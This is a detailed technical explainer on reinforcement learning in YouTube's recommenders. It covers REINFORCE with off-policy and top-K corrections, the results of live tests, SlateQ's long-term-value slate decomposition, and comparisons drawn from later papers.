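| Method | 3,513 films | 10,210 films |
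|---|---|---|
| One weight for the entire list (BanditNet) | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| Top-K REINFORCE | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Predicting ratings, with bias correction (Value-DR) | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' method (Adaptive-RIIPS) | 32.3 | 28.3 |

BanditNet did poorly because its weight is a product of one ratio per film on the list, and such products can become extremely large, as they do over a long trajectory. Liu and colleagues' method gives each film a separate weight and adds a setting that controls how concentrated the policy becomes. They argue that concentration is especially dangerous for rare types of user. If the log contains only a few recommendations for such a user, one chance success with a seldom-shown item gets a huge weight and can dominate the policy. Their test covers only single lists of films, so it doesn't measure rewards that build up over an evening.

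### Capping the weights

Even a single ratio can become very large, either because the new policy gives a high probability to a video that the old systems rarely showed or because the estimate of β is too low. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating a policy's value from logs. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of logged events, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as much data to keep the same bound.

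Chen and colleagues limit each weight to a maximum *c*:

weight = min(π/β, c)

In the live system, the cap *c* is e³, or about 20. Suppose the new policy would show a video 1 percent of the time and the old systems showed it 0.01 percent of the time. The correct weight is 100, so the cap reduces the example's influence to a fifth of what it should be. This creates a bias towards videos the old systems showed often, which the weights were meant to correct.

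The ten-item simulation illustrates the size of this bias. Item 10 makes up 1/55 of the log, so a policy that always chose it would need a weight of 55. With weights capped at e³ (about 20), a calculation shows that training settles at about 41 percent for item 10 and 59 percent for item 9, which gives a mean reward of 9.4 instead of 10. In a real log, where many successes are due to chance, the reduction in noise can easily outweigh this modest loss.

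The engineers also tried dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, which for large batches amounts to lowering the learning rate. In another test, they penalized the new policy for moving away from the old one. Neither method worked better than capping the weights.

Another option is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the rewards. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for the baseline that makes the gradient least noisy without adding bias. A baseline would also make the YouTube model lower the scores of unclicked videos, because their reward would be negative instead of zero.

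### The missing ranker

The derivation leaves out the ranker and assumes the candidate generator alone fills the page. For this reason, Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues (2026) class the YouTube method as single-stage in *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking*. They derive gradients for a generator whose candidates go to a fixed ranker.

The exact gradient is a poor training signal because it raises or lowers the probability of an entire set of candidates at once. Suppose the generator nominates A, B and C, the ranker shows A and B, and the viewer likes A but dislikes B. The reward for A raises the probability of all three, including B and the unseen C. The gradient's noise also grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Kiyohara and colleagues instead adjust only the probability that the rewarded item appears in any candidate set, which is the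 same idea as Chen and colleagues' α. This adds some bias, but they prove that the generator still learns to separate the best K items from the rest if the ranker is reasonably good.

In a simulation with 1,000 users, 1,000 items and 20 candidates, the method reached 95 percent of the comparison method's final performance about three times as fast. It failed only when the ranker favored the worst items. On KuaiRec, a dataset of short-video viewing, it performed better early in training with 50, 100 and 200 candidates. By the end of training, the comparison method performed better with 50 and 100 candidates, but not with 200. These tests used fresh data from the policy being trained, so they don't measure how well the method learns from old logs.

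Other researchers include the ranker in the importance weight. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) describes a method by Ma and colleagues in which π is the probability that the generator and the ranker together show a video. The importance weight is this probability divided by the logging probability, and training updates only the generator. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-$k$ Policy Decomposition* (2026) also trains the generator for a given ranker, and notes that a different ranker needs a different generator. At YouTube, a change to the ranker could therefore leave every generator trained this way out of date.

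### Correcting more than one step

The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) described the first-order approximation as trading bias for lower variance. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. Their weight multiplies the ratio for the current recommendation by the ratios for the next few, up to a fixed number, and then applies a cap. If it uses only the current recommendation's ratio, it is the same as YouTube's weight.

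The data come from Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. The system recommends one track at a time, so it doesn't have to fill a page. A like earns a reward of 1, and listening to a whole track earns 0.1. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and the total covers a session, which is an unbroken series of recommended tracks. Searches and other unprompted choices by the listener are part of the state but don't count as recommendations.

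The researchers first trained a transformer, a type of neural network that reads sequences, to predict which track the old system would recommend next. They froze this model and used it as their estimate of β. They then trained a copy of it with REINFORCE to produce the new policy. For comparison, they gave two other copies the same amount of further training, one to predict the next recommended track and the other to predict only tracks that the listener liked or finished.

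The comparison of the policies on the final week of data combined reweighted logs with a model that predicts how listeners react. This "doubly robust" estimate is roughly unbiased if either the reweighting or the model is accurate.

| Training method | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track | 0.6046 |
| Predict liked or finished tracks | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, no correction | 0.6130 |
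| REINFORCE, 1 ratio | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, up to 5 ratios | 0.6292 |
| REINFORCE, up to 10 ratios | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, up to 15 ratios | 0.6295 |

Without correction, REINFORCE did worse than simply predicting tracks that people like. The first ratio provided about two-thirds of the total gain from correction, and the next nine provided the rest. Chen and colleagues' approximation, which uses only the first ratio, therefore kept most of the benefit on this dataset. Using more ratios helped a little, but the differences beyond five are tiny, and the results don't include margins of error.

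The best cap was 0.5, compared with YouTube's 20. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Matveev and colleagues divide by the total weight, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. With a cap of 0.5, all examples with a weight above 0.5 count equally. The correction therefore mainly reduces the influence of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to repeat, and does little to boost rare successes.

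Their weight still leaves out the ratios for earlier steps, which would correct for how often the new policy reaches a given state. Reweighting can also be unreliable when β is itself an estimate. Using reweighted logs alone, the researchers calculated a reward of 1.47 per session for their policy, while the sessions in the log had earned an average of 0.59. They attribute the gap to the capped weights and errors in the estimate of β. All of these results come from recorded data, and Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that such results can't replace a live A/B test.

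## What the live tests of the REINFORCE recommender showed

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on YouTube, using a candidate generator that was already supplying videos to the homepage and the "Up Next" panel. The models kept training throughout each test on data less than a day old, and the main measure was ViewTime.

The engineers adopted improvements as they went along, so the control in one test was often the version that had won an earlier test. Each adopted version also supplied training data for the next test. For both reasons, the percentages below can't be added together to get the project's total effect. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

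| New version | Control | ViewTime | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some nominations drawn at random | Always the top-scoring videos | No significant change | – |
| The same, plus training on the resulting data | Top-scoring videos, no such data | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | Examples weighted by reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard off-policy correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
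| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | – |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | – |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | – |
| K = 32 | K = 16 | About the same | – |
| Weights capped at e⁵ | Weights capped at e³ | −0.52% | – |

The paper doesn't give the number of users in each test or any margins of error.

### Exploring among likely videos

The generator explores by drawing some nominations at random from a viewer's highest-scoring videos, with better odds for higher scores. This is called Boltzmann exploration. Chen and colleagues chose it over random picks from the whole catalogue, which would most likely have included inappropriate videos. Suppose the system needs 100 nominations for the viewer who likes cooking and considers her top 1,000 videos. It might take the 80 most probable and draw the other 20 from the remaining 920. A pottery video ranked 400th could then be nominated, but a video ranked 50,000th could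 not, even if it scores low only because the model has little data on it. The candidates are called "safe" because the model predicts she might like them, not because their content has been checked.

The first test measured whether randomly drawn nominations put viewers off. Both groups used the same trained model, but some of the treatment group's nominations were drawn at random. ViewTime did not change significantly. The test couldn't detect the main benefit of exploration, which is better training data.

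For the second test, the engineers divided users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 percent. The first two groups received top-scoring nominations from a model trained on data from those two groups. The third received randomly drawn nominations from a model trained on data from the first and third groups. Each model learned from 95 percent of users, and about one-nineteenth of the training data for the third group's model came from exploration. ViewTime in the third group was 0.07 percent higher, a statistically significant difference.

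The better data probably explains this gain, but the design doesn't isolate the data's effect, because the third group had both a different model and random draws. The first test found no significant effect from the draws alone, but it covered only a small share of traffic and could have missed an effect as small as 0.07 percent. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once all users contributed exploratory data, but did not publish a later measurement.

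### More videos in the same time

The next test added the off-policy correction. The control model weighted each logged example only by its reward, while the new model also used the importance weight.

The correction changed the nominations much as the ten-item simulation predicted. The engineers ranked videos by how often the control model nominated them and checked where the new model's nominations fell in that ranking. The share of nominations from outside the top ranks nearly tripled. However, the ranker still selected which nominations viewers saw.

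ViewTime did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53 percent more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". The evidence for that is thin, because if total viewing time stayed the same, the average time per video fell by about half a percent. Viewers may have found more videos worth opening, or they may have watched shorter videos or given up on them sooner. YouTube stopped using views as its main target in 2012 because the count can rise for any of these reasons.

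### Gains from planning for a whole page

The largest gain came from the top-K correction, which stops training from putting nearly all the probability on a single video. ViewTime rose by 0.85 percent compared with the standard correction, and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent, so the average time per video rose by about 1 percent. Chen and colleagues also counted this as an improvement, even though people viewed fewer videos. Neither test has a published measure of whether people liked what they watched.

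A 0.85 percent gain in watch time is large by YouTube's standards. In 2016, its engineers were looking for changes that would add as little as 0.2 percent. If the gain held for all users, it would add 8.5 million hours to every billion hours of viewing.

The engineers then varied K, the number of draws that the training formula assumes. Setting K to 1, which turns the top-K correction back into the standard one, lowered ViewTime by 0.66 percent in a five-day test. This reversed most of the original gain, so that gain was unlikely to be due to chance. K = 2 recovered about half the loss, and K = 32 did about as well as K = 16.

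In a follow-up test, K = 8 beat the live system's value of 16 by 0.15 percent, so the benefit of spreading probability across the page evidently has a limit. At K = 16, training does little to raise a video's probability further once it reaches 20 percent. At K = 8, the effect at that point is three times as strong, so the policy can favour the best videos somewhat more.

In the last test, raising the cap on importance weights from e³ (about 20) to e⁵ (about 148) reduced ViewTime by 0.52 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high cap can make the model overfit to a few logged recommendations that happened to earn a large reward. For example, the old systems might have shown a documentary to one cooking fan in 10,000, and one of them happened to watch videos all evening afterwards. With the higher cap, her evening could count as much as 148 ordinary ones. The higher cap reduced bias,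 but the extra noise evidently outweighed that benefit.

### "Long term" meant 4 to 10 hours

Chen and colleagues say their goal is to maximize each user's "long term satisfaction", and present the live tests as evidence of progress towards it. But their definition of the problem gives clicks and watch time as examples of satisfaction measures, and the reward covers only the next 4 to 10 hours. When the cooking fan opens the homepage at eight in the evening, that period includes the rest of her evening and perhaps the night, but it may not include the next evening, when she decides whether to open YouTube again.

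The tests lasted longer than the reward period, so ViewTime would have captured some return visits over the following days, but not slower changes. YouTube's decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos lowered watch time for weeks before raising it, so a five-day test would probably have counted against that decision.

A more basic limitation is that the control and treatment models used the same reward function in every test, so the tests did not measure what YouTube gained by adding up rewards over several hours instead of counting only the immediate response. Exploration, importance weights and the top-K multiplier would also be useful in a recommender that ignored later rewards. Engineers could isolate the value of looking ahead by training two otherwise identical models, one with the usual reward and one with γ set to zero. The paper includes no such test, and no comparison of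 REINFORCE with a model that only predicts clicks or watch time.

The generator was also one of many, and Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the videos people saw came from it. A 0.85 percent increase in viewing is impressive for a single source, but it is little guide to how a system that relied on REINFORCE throughout would behave. The tests are good evidence that correcting for biased logs and planning for a whole page increased viewing over a few days. They are much weaker evidence about satisfaction, and they don't show that looking further ahead caused the gains.

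### Response models and a critic

In *User Response Models to Improve a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2021), Chen, Chang and colleagues at Google added models of how users respond to recommendations. These models can learn from both clicked and ignored videos, whereas the main policy in the 2019 system learned only from recommendations that earned a reward.

In 2022, Chen, Xu and colleagues published *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*. An actor-critic method trains two models together. The actor is the policy that chooses recommendations, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow from a recommendation if the actor also makes the later choices.

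Using a critic addresses a weakness of REINFORCE's first-order approximation. In the earlier example, the first episode of a cooking series seemed to be worth only 10.5 minutes because the old systems offered the next episodes one time in ten. A critic can learn separately that the first episode brings 8 minutes and that offering the rest brings another 25. If the new policy would offer the rest nine times in ten, the critic can value the first episode at 8 + 0.9 × 25 = 30.5 minutes without multiplying a long series of importance weights. However, the actor then learns from the critic's estimates, which can be wrong, especially for videos that rarely appear in the logs.

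### Language models as candidate generators

By 2025, YouTube was using a very different kind of generator. *PLUM* describes a system built on Google's Gemini language models that recommends both Shorts and longer videos. The system writes out the identifiers of videos a viewer might watch next, much as a chatbot writes words, instead of searching for the videos nearest to the viewer's position in an abstract space.

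This requires IDs that carry information about the videos. Recommenders have traditionally given each video an arbitrary ID and learned a separate vector for it, which works poorly for videos that few people have watched. A Semantic ID is a short sequence of codes derived from the video's content. The first code represents a broad group of similar videos, and each later code narrows that group. Two jazz performances might share their first codes, so the model can apply what it has learned about one to the other. Training also gives similar IDs to videos that people often watch together.

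The engineers add these codes to the language model's vocabulary and continue its training on YouTube data, half of it viewing histories and half descriptions of videos. They then train it to predict the ID of a video the viewer clicked from the viewer's history and the current context. To produce several candidates, the model uses beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences at each step. More than 95 percent of the generated IDs match real videos. Sampling the codes at random gave more variety but performed worse, so this generator, unlike the 2019 one, doesn't draw its nominations at random.

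Language skills added little to the results in one comparison. The engineers gave the same YouTube training to a Gemini model and to a network with random starting weights. With ten guesses each, the Gemini model found the next day's target video 28 percent of the time and the other network 27 percent.

The training rule resembles REINFORCE without the off-policy correction. A "handcrafted" reward determines which clicks enter the training data. If clicks enter in proportion to their reward, each one raises the clicked video's probability, on average, as much as the uncorrected REINFORCE update would. The published formula has no importance weight, so training should favour videos that earlier systems showed often. The paper doesn't specify whether the reward includes anything that happens after the clicked video.

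Even so, the new generator recommended a wider range of videos. The engineers counted how many different videos made up 95 percent of each generator's impressions. The new generator's count was 2.6 times that of YouTube's best existing generator for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. Semantic IDs probably helped by letting the model recommend videos with little viewing history.

For long videos, people clicked the new generator's recommendations 1.42 times as often but watched each video for only 0.72 times as long. Minutes per impression, the quantity the 2016 ranker predicted, were therefore almost the same (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). For Shorts, they were 1.5 times as high.

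Adding any new source of candidates might help, so as a control in the live test, the engineers let the best existing generator nominate the same number of extra videos. Compared with that control, the language model increased views of long videos by 0.80 percent and their satisfaction score by 0.06 percent. For Shorts, both measures rose by 0.39 percent. The published results don't include total viewing time, so they can't be compared directly with the ViewTime figures from 2019.

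YouTube also uses Semantic IDs outside this generator. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report replacing the individual video IDs in the homepage ranker with Semantic IDs. Overall performance stayed level, but measures of clicks on new videos improved by 0.59 to 1.11 percent.

A separate change used the codes to reconstruct an approximate description of each video's content inside the model. Storing the full descriptions of 200 watched videos would take about 200 kilobytes per training example, which is usually too much at YouTube's scale. In the watch-page ranker, the change raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.80 percent on that page but only 0.09 percent across YouTube. This measure combines prolonged watch time with actions such as likes and saves, but Google doesn't publish the formula.

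### Whether REINFORCE still runs

YouTube still uses reinforcement learning, at least in its ranker. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that ranks videos on the watch page. The model is value-based, meaning that it estimates the long-term value of a ranking, and its reward comes from what users do during a session. Chen and colleagues had rejected value-based methods for candidate generation, where the model must choose among millions of videos, but a ranker considers only the nominated candidates.

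Language-model agents now redesign parts of this ranker, including its reward. In one case, an agent analysed user logs and added a signal for whether a person is actively engaging with the site's content. The new reward raised YouTube's undisclosed sitewide metric by 0.05 percent and the metric for the page by 0.17 percent. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results of live experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get better at earning its reward while users become less satisfied, so they judge each new reward by live metrics that take days or weeks to collect.

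In 2019, Chen and colleagues described the REINFORCE generator as running stably in production. In 2025, *PLUM* used as its benchmark the best generator then in production, which engineers had refined since "early work such as" the REINFORCE paper. That generator supplied most of the recommendations that users saw, but it was a transformer, not the recurrent network of 2019. *PLUM* doesn't specify whether the generator was still trained with REINFORCE.

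Li and colleagues also describe a transformer generator and evaluate it by how well it predicts the next video. Engineers typically use this test for models trained only to imitate past viewing, but they can also use it for models trained with REINFORCE, so it doesn't show how the generator was trained. YouTube runs many generators side by side, so it may still use the old one alongside newer ones. Google has not published enough to establish whether any of them still learns by REINFORCE.

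## SlateQ: valuing a whole page of recommendations

The REINFORCE tests did not settle whether a recommender gains anything by counting later rewards. Ie and colleagues tested this more directly on YouTube's homepage. Their method, SlateQ, estimates each video's long-term value (LTV), which is the total present and later engagement predicted to follow from watching it. It then combines these estimates into a value for the whole page, accounting for how the videos compete for the viewer's click.

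### Q-values and two ways to learn them

A Q-value is the total reward to expect after taking an action in a given state. If the action is to show a slate A, then

Q(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, A) · V(s′)

R is the expected immediate engagement with the slate. P(s′|s, A) is the probability that the viewer's next state is s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state, given how the system will choose later slates.

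Nobody knows these probabilities, so engineers estimate Q from logged visits. Suppose the log contains a state s, a slate A, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next slate A′. SARSA, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, makes the update

Q(s, A) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, A) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, A′)]

The learning rate α controls how far one example moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 10 minutes, the viewer watches for 8, the next slate has an estimated value of 6 and γ is 0.9, the new target is 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4 minutes. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to that target, from 10 to 10.34.

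Q-learning makes the same update but replaces Q(s′, A′) with the highest Q-value of any slate the system could have shown next. It therefore estimates long-term value as if the system will always show the best slate from then on, whereas SARSA's estimate assumes that the system that produced the data keeps choosing the slates.

In the cooking series example, SARSA values the first episode at 10.5 minutes because the old systems rarely offered the rest, while Q-learning values it at 33 minutes. SARSA can reach the same answer in two rounds of training. The first model learns that offering the rest is worth 25 minutes once someone has finished episode one, so the new system starts making that offer. As long as it still shows episode one to some people, the next batch of logs will include evenings with 33 minutes of viewing.

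### Too many slates

Neither method works if every slate is a separate action. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues calculate in *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that 1,000 items and ten places allow about 10³⁰ slates, too many for any system to show each one even once. A model that treats slates as unrelated actions also learns nothing about one slate from another that shares nine of its ten videos. And the system would have to find the best slate in tens of milliseconds.

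*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (2015) had already proposed three methods for this problem. According to Ie and colleagues, two of them amount to assuming that the system can make a user consume a particular item. The third avoids this assumption but has to learn a value for every full slate.

### Two assumptions and a proof

SlateQ avoids this by assuming that a viewer picks at most one video from a slate. Clicking nothing counts as picking a "null item", so she always picks exactly one option. The method also assumes that the reward and her next state depend only on the item she picks, not on the videos she passed over.

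Ie and colleagues argue that the single-choice assumption is reasonable because people watch one YouTube video at a time. If a viewer returns to the page for another, the log records a new choice in a new state. The other assumption, that only the video she watches affects her later behavior, is less secure. She might ignore a pottery video tonight but search for pottery tomorrow because she saw the thumbnail. Ie and colleagues acknowledge such effects but consider the assumption reasonable where watching a video affects people much more than seeing its thumbnail.

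Write Q̄(s, i) for the LTV of item *i*, which is the value to expect once the viewer has picked it:

Q̄(s, i) = R(s, i) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, i) · V(s′)

Under the two assumptions, the slate's expected reward is an average over the items she might pick, and so are the probabilities of her next state:

R(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) · R(s, i)

P(s′|s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) · P(s′|s, i)

Substituting both into the definition of Q(s, A) and collecting the terms for each item gives

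Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) · [R(s, i) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, i) · V(s′)] = Σ P(i|s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

The value of a slate is therefore the sum, over its items, of the probability that the viewer picks the item times the item's LTV. The model needs to learn only one value per video in each state. After a click on video *i*, the SARSA update becomes

Q̄(s, i) ← (1 − α) · Q̄(s, i) + α · [r + γ · Σ P(j|s′, A′) · Q̄(s′, j)]

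where the last sum is the value of the next slate. Every click on a video now improves the estimate for that video, whatever else was on the page. Ie and colleagues show that the estimates converge to the correct slate values if the assumptions hold, the choice probabilities are right and every video gets enough exposure.

A separate model supplies the choice probabilities. In the version Ie and colleagues mainly use, each item has an appeal *v*, and the probability that the viewer picks it is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the options, including the null item. Most recommenders already predict clicks, and engineers can use those predictions as the appeal.

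### How an attractive video can make a page worse

Suppose a page has room for two of three videos.

| Item | Appeal | LTV | Appeal × LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null item | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Video A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Video B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Video C | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A simple rule called top-k sorts the videos by appeal times LTV and takes the first *k*. Here it picks A and B. The total appeal on that page is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the page is worth (12 + 10)/5 = 4.4. The best pair is B and C, worth (10 + 6)/3 = 5.33.

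Video A lowers the page's value because it takes clicks from B. On the page with A and B, the viewer picks A 60 percent of the time and B only 20 percent. On the page with B and C, she picks each a third of the time. The page with B and C is worth more even though she is more likely to click nothing on it, 33 percent of the time instead of 20.

Under this choice model, adding a video raises a page's value only if the video's LTV is higher than the page's current value. A page with only B is worth 10/2 = 5, so adding C, with an LTV of 6, raises its value, and adding A, with an LTV of 4, lowers it. A would lower it even more if A were more appealing.

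### Finding the best page

With 1,000 candidates, checking every possible set of ten videos is out of the question. Ie and colleagues instead turn the search into a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Let xᵢ be 1 if video *i* is on the page and 0 if it isn't, and let v₀ be the appeal of the null item, whose value is zero here. The task is to maximize

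Σ xᵢ · vᵢ · Q̄ᵢ / (v₀ + Σ xᵢ · vᵢ), with Σ xᵢ = k

This isn't a linear program yet, because each xᵢ must be 0 or 1 and the objective is a ratio. The first obstacle disappears thanks to a result from research on which products a shop should stock: even if the program may put fractions of items on the page, there is always a best solution without fractions. To remove the ratio, define t = 1/(v₀ + Σ xᵢ · vᵢ) and yᵢ = t · xᵢ. The task becomes to maximize

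Σ yᵢ · vᵢ · Q̄ᵢ

subject to t · v₀ + Σ yᵢ · vᵢ = 1, Σ yᵢ = k · t, and 0 ≤ yᵢ ≤ t. In the example, the solution is t = 1/3, with y = 1/3 for B and C and 0 for A, which gives 5.33. (Ie and colleagues print the program without the limit yᵢ ≤ t. Taken literally, their version could count B twice and arrive at a false value of 6.67.)

The SlateQ paper also considers a greedy method, which adds one video at a time and recalculates the page's value after each. In the example, it picks B and then C. It can still miss the best page, because the best first video isn't always part of that page. Top-k has no guarantee either, and the value of its pages can be arbitrarily far below the best.

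YouTube's live test nevertheless used top-k. Solving a linear program on every visit is too slow for a live recommender, while top-k only requires scoring and sorting the candidates, as the existing ranker already did. The homepage also scrolls, so there is no fixed *k*. Sorting by appeal times LTV at least puts the highest-scoring videos where people are most likely to see them.

### Simulated users

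Before the live test, Ie and colleagues ran simulations in which the recommender picks three of ten candidate items at each step. Each item belongs to one of 20 topics, 14 with mostly low-quality items and six with mostly high-quality ones. Simulated users choose by topic because they can't judge an item's quality until they consume it. They start with a limited amount of time, and better items use less of it, so good recommendations lead to longer sessions. Consuming an item also tends to strengthen a user's existing like or dislike of its topic, so the recommender can increase total engagement partly by changing what users want.

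One experiment compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning on whole slates, for which there were 1,140 possible actions.

| Method | Average engagement per session | Average item quality | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 160.6 | −0.61 | 58% |
| Q-learning on whole slates | 164.2 | −0.51 | 57% |
| SlateQ with SARSA | 170.7 | −0.53 | 71% |

SlateQ's gain over random slates was nearly three times that of whole-slate Q-learning, which took about six times as long to train. In theory, whole-slate Q-learning would eventually find the best policy, but it had too many slates to learn about. It recommended slightly better items than SlateQ, but people clicked them less often. The two versions of the paper differ on whether SlateQ built these slates with top-k or the greedy method.

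In a 2022 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea repeated this comparison in a simulation with shifting user preferences. SlateQ outperformed whole-slate Q-learning by 10.57 percent, but with a moderate discount factor, both methods behaved myopically.

Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ with an incorrect choice model. SlateQ still assumed that users weigh all the items against each other, but the simulated users now read down the page and paid less attention to each successive item.

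| Method | Engagement, right choice model | Engagement, wrong choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k | 166.3 | 163.6 |
| SARSA, top-k | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| Q-learning, top-k in training and use | 168.4 | 166.5 |
| Q-learning, linear program in training, top-k in use | 169.0 | 167.5 |
| Q-learning, linear program in both | 174.6 | 167.6 |

SlateQ beat the myopic recommender in both cases. The last two rows show that building each page with the linear program instead of top-k added 5.6 points when the choice model was right, but only 0.1 when it was wrong. The linear program finds the exact best page according to the choice model, but a model of real viewers is always partly wrong, so top-k looks like a sensible compromise.

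The comparison with the myopic recommender is weaker evidence about YouTube. Ie and colleagues built the simulation so that higher-quality items lengthen sessions, which guarantees that planning ahead can improve results. They also gave the recommender each item's quality and each user's interests, which a real system has to infer.

### Three weeks on the homepage

In the live test, the engineers replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in YouTube's homepage ranker with LTV for a small share of users and left the ranker's other predictions in place. The new model had the same network structure and input features as the control, which YouTube had already optimized heavily for immediate engagement.

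The model learned by SARSA from pairs of consecutive homepage visits. For each clicked video, the training target was the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of the next visit's page. The engineers computed that value with a second copy of the network, which they updated only periodically, because the target would otherwise change with every training step.

In the published pseudocode, the choice probabilities for the videos on the next page add up to 1, with no null item to represent clicking nothing. This assumes the viewer is certain to click something on the next visit. If implemented as written, the pseudocode would overstate the value of later visits for people who often open YouTube and leave without watching.

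The discount depends on the time between visits. If γ were 0.9 and the time scale *c* were one day, a reward one day later would count for 90 percent of its value, and a reward a week later for 48 percent. Trajectories could span days, up to an undisclosed maximum, so they could include rewards from well beyond the few hours that the REINFORCE generator counts.

Engagement was higher in the treatment group throughout the three weeks, and the difference was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues don't give the size of the increase in the text, but a chart in *SLATEQ* (2019), the shorter conference version of their paper, plots it on an axis marked from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so the gain was probably in that range.

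That is a sizeable effect for a ranker that was already highly tuned. The experiment also comes much closer than the REINFORCE tests to isolating the benefit of accounting for future engagement, because the main difference between the groups was whether the engagement score included later visits.

Part of the gain could also have come from giving engagement more weight against the ranker's other objectives. LTV adds later engagement to immediate engagement, so it is normally the larger number, and replacing immediate engagement with LTV would have increased that weight unless the engineers rescaled it. Ie and colleagues don't mention any rescaling. They also don't define engagement precisely or report whether viewers were more satisfied.

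The test may also understate what the method could achieve. SARSA values a video based on what the system that produced the training data later recommends. Only a small share of users had the new ranker, so if the training data came from all users, the LTVs mostly reflected the old ranker's later recommendations. Ie and colleagues describe the result as a single step of improvement, and further steps might have improved it more.

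A second chart breaks the change down by position on the page. The top three positions accounted for about 95 percent of engagement, and the gains came from highly ranked videos. Ie and colleagues take this as a sign that top-k works reasonably well on YouTube, but they didn't compare it with the greedy method or the linear program on real viewers.

### SlateQ and REINFORCE compared

Google published the two systems within a few months of each other, and two people appear to have contributed to both. Paul Covington is an author of each paper, and Chen and colleagues thank Craig Boutilier, a SlateQ author, for his comments. The two methods divide the work of recommendation differently.

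| | REINFORCE | SlateQ |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Candidate generator | Ranker |
| Chooses from | Millions of videos | About 1,000 candidates |
| Learns | The probability of recommending each video | The LTV of each video once clicked |
| Training data | Logs from many systems, reweighted | Consecutive homepage visits, not reweighted |
| Rewards counted | Over 4 to 10 hours | Over an undisclosed number of days |
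| Competition within a page | Ignored | Part of the choice model |
| Control group in live tests | Same reward | Immediate engagement only |

SlateQ has to score every candidate, which is practical for a thousand videos but not for the whole catalogue. *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* therefore describes it as suitable only for two-stage systems. REINFORCE can search the whole catalogue, but it needs importance weights.

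SARSA doesn't need those weights because it estimates how much engagement follows a click under the system that produced the data, which is easier than directly calculating how a very different policy would perform. The drawback is that the policy improves in steps, with new data needed after each one.

SlateQ and REINFORCE's top-K correction both assume that a viewer picks at most one video from a page, but the top-K correction also assumes that each video's return is independent of the others. Deffayet and colleagues argue that these assumptions conflict. If the viewer makes only one choice, a click on one video rules out a click on the rest, so the videos' returns can't be independent unless click probabilities don't depend on the videos. SlateQ avoids the contradiction by letting each video's chance of a click depend on the other videos on the page.

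### When viewers click more than once

Deffayet and colleagues tested both approaches in six simulators where users could click several items on the same page. Each simulated user saw 100 pages of ten items, drawn from a collection of 1,000. Users got bored with a topic after clicking on it too often, so a recommender had to plan ahead to do well. SlateQ received the true relevance of every item and the true click model, an advantage no real system has.

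| Method | Clicks per user, lowest to highest of the six simulators |
|---|---|
| Random slates | 33–34 |
| Most relevant items at each step | 79–108 |
| SlateQ | 118–210 |
| REINFORCE | 214–250 |
| GeMS, Deffayet and colleagues' method | 243–305 |

SlateQ easily beat a recommender that had exact information about which items each user would find most relevant at that moment but didn't plan ahead. It lost to REINFORCE in every simulator, and did worst in the two where users lost interest in pages dominated by one topic. Deffayet and colleagues suggest that the single-choice assumption and the top-k shortcut hurt its performance. REINFORCE's training was unstable and never converged, so its scores come from the best version saved during training.

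These results are most damaging for services where people choose several items at once, such as a shop or a playlist, and less so for YouTube, where watching one video interrupts the browsing. Ie and colleagues describe a correction for multiple choices, and list clicks on several items and the influence of unclicked items as future work.

GeMS avoids both assumptions by using logged slates and clicks to learn how to compress an entire slate into a short list of numbers. The reinforcement-learning program chooses these numbers, and a decoder turns them into a slate. GeMS can therefore learn that some items work well together, although its tests also used only simulated users.

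Another practical limit is that SlateQ assumes a user chooses at most one item from each slate. Singha Roy, Tragos and colleagues trained it on a public dataset of news clicks for their 2024 paper, *Simulating Real-World News Consumption*. Many readers had clicked several articles from one list, so the researchers had to split those records into separate single choices. They then simulated sessions for readers held back from training and checked how often the recommended slates contained the articles those readers had clicked. For readers with broad interests, SlateQ's slates contained them 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for slates chosen by predicted clicks alone.

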